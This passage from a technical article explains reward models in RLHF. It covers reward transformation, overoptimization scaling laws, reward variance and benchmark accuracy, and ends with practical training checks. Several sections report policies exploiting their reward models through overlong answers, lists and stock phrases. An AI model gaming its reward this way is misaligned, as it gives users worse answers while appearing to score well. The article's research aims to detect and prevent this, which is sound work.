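Subtracting r_ref removes the constant for the prompt, and the logarithm of the logistic function flattens out at high rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a penalty weight of 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller change seems more sensible, because people would notice little difference between the responses and the reward model probably can't measure that difference reliably.

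The transformation also changes what happens when a developer adds two rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

| Response | Beats the reference on helpfulness | Beats it on harmlessness | Sum of raw rewards above the reference | Probability of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Z | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw sums tie because Z's harmlessness makes up for its poor helpfulness. Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so Y wins. Multiplying them assumes that people judge the two qualities independently once they have seen the response.

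Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness, and the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses for helpfulness. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to two separate judges. Models trained with the transformed reward also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

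Subtracting the reference without the curve made no difference, as expected from the cancellation argument. Using the curve with a reference of zero for every prompt made results worse, because a score of zero means something different for each prompt.

This doesn't contradict the case for order consistency, because the transformation can't change which of n responses scores highest under a single reward model. It can change the result when two reward models are combined, and Wang and colleagues found that it then improved both best-of-n results and reinforcement learning.

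### Searching for high scores

A search ranker scores existing pages, whereas a language model in training, known as the policy, changes what it writes to raise its reward. It therefore tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a bad kind of response that makes up one in 1,000 samples. Best-of-4 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of four responses, will pick one about 0.4% of the time, but best-of-1,000 sampling will do so 63% of the time.

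Over-optimization occurs when the reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90% of the pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

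They measured the policy's change by its KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over its responses, where π and π₀ are the new and original probabilities of a response. For best-of-n sampling, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold reward is 0.90 at n = 10, peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

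Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold reward declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, and more optimization would never lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed responses unlike the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from answers of ordinary length that longer is better, then give high rewards to absurdly long ones. Their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and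 what people want, because the gold model is correct by definition.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

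More preference data allows more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow roughly in line with log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels had no noise. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The tests covered best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing samples, not actual training of a policy.

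Generative reward models have the same weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a judge that reasons before answering reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained against the same kind of judge, but one without special training, was ahead at 542. With Beam's first training recipe, ratings also peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The final recipe penalized long answers, and its ratings rose throughout training.

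### Does pair accuracy predict the result?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse language models after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them new and written by people. In most of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Prompts in the Ties category, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a bigger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

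Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tasks such as math and coding, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and task performance. Benchmark scores predicted results less well when they trained the same language model with 17 reward models using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy or had been trained on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

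Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are, which affects how quickly a policy learns from them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, the spread of rewards over the responses that the policy is likely to write. If these responses have almost equal rewards, each is close to the average, so training changes its probability only slightly. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

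The test used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and another reward model served as the true reward. All the reward models were on a common scale, and the table shows three of them.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
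| True reward with its gaps reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These correlations come from very few reward models, and the negative one partly reflects the inclusion of a model whose gaps were deliberately reduced. High variance wasn't enough either. In a second experiment, an inaccurate reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

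*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that three kinds of reward model performed alike in best-of-n sampling, but that two of them quickly degraded the policy under PPO.

It also matters which pairs a reward model gets wrong. Shang and colleagues showed that training can stall on a mediocre response that the policy already writes often, so wrongly giving it a low reward can speed up progress. Errors on very rare responses do little harm if training is short enough that those responses stay rare. Accuracy measures that account for these effects usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

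*R-Align* (2026) likewise found that the accuracy of generative reward models' verdicts predicted little about the performance of the models trained with them. A score based on checks of both the verdicts and the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance on one benchmark. Overall, the evidence supports using benchmark accuracy to choose a reward model for best-of-n sampling, but not as the only test before reinforcement learning.

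### Checks to run

Before training:

1. Sample several responses from the policy for each of a few hundred training prompts, and measure the spread of their rewards. Put competing reward models on a common scale first.
2. Ask people to compare some of these responses, and measure accuracy on their choices as well as on a public benchmark.
3. Subtract the reward of a reference response before applying a cutoff or a curved transformation across prompts.
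4. If the method treats σ(score difference) as a probability, check its calibration. Among pairs where the model gives one response an 80% chance, that response should win about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2 were only imperfectly correlated, so a high benchmark score can't replace this check.
5. Score several equally correct answers to the same question, and make sure the gaps between them are small.
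6. Run a short training trial with the actual policy and each of the leading reward models.

During training:

1. At regular intervals, have people or a judge that plays no part in training compare the policy's responses with those of the starting model.
2. Track length, lists and stock phrases, since a sudden increase may be an early sign of over-optimization.
3. Keep the version that does best in the outside comparison, even if a later one has a higher reward.
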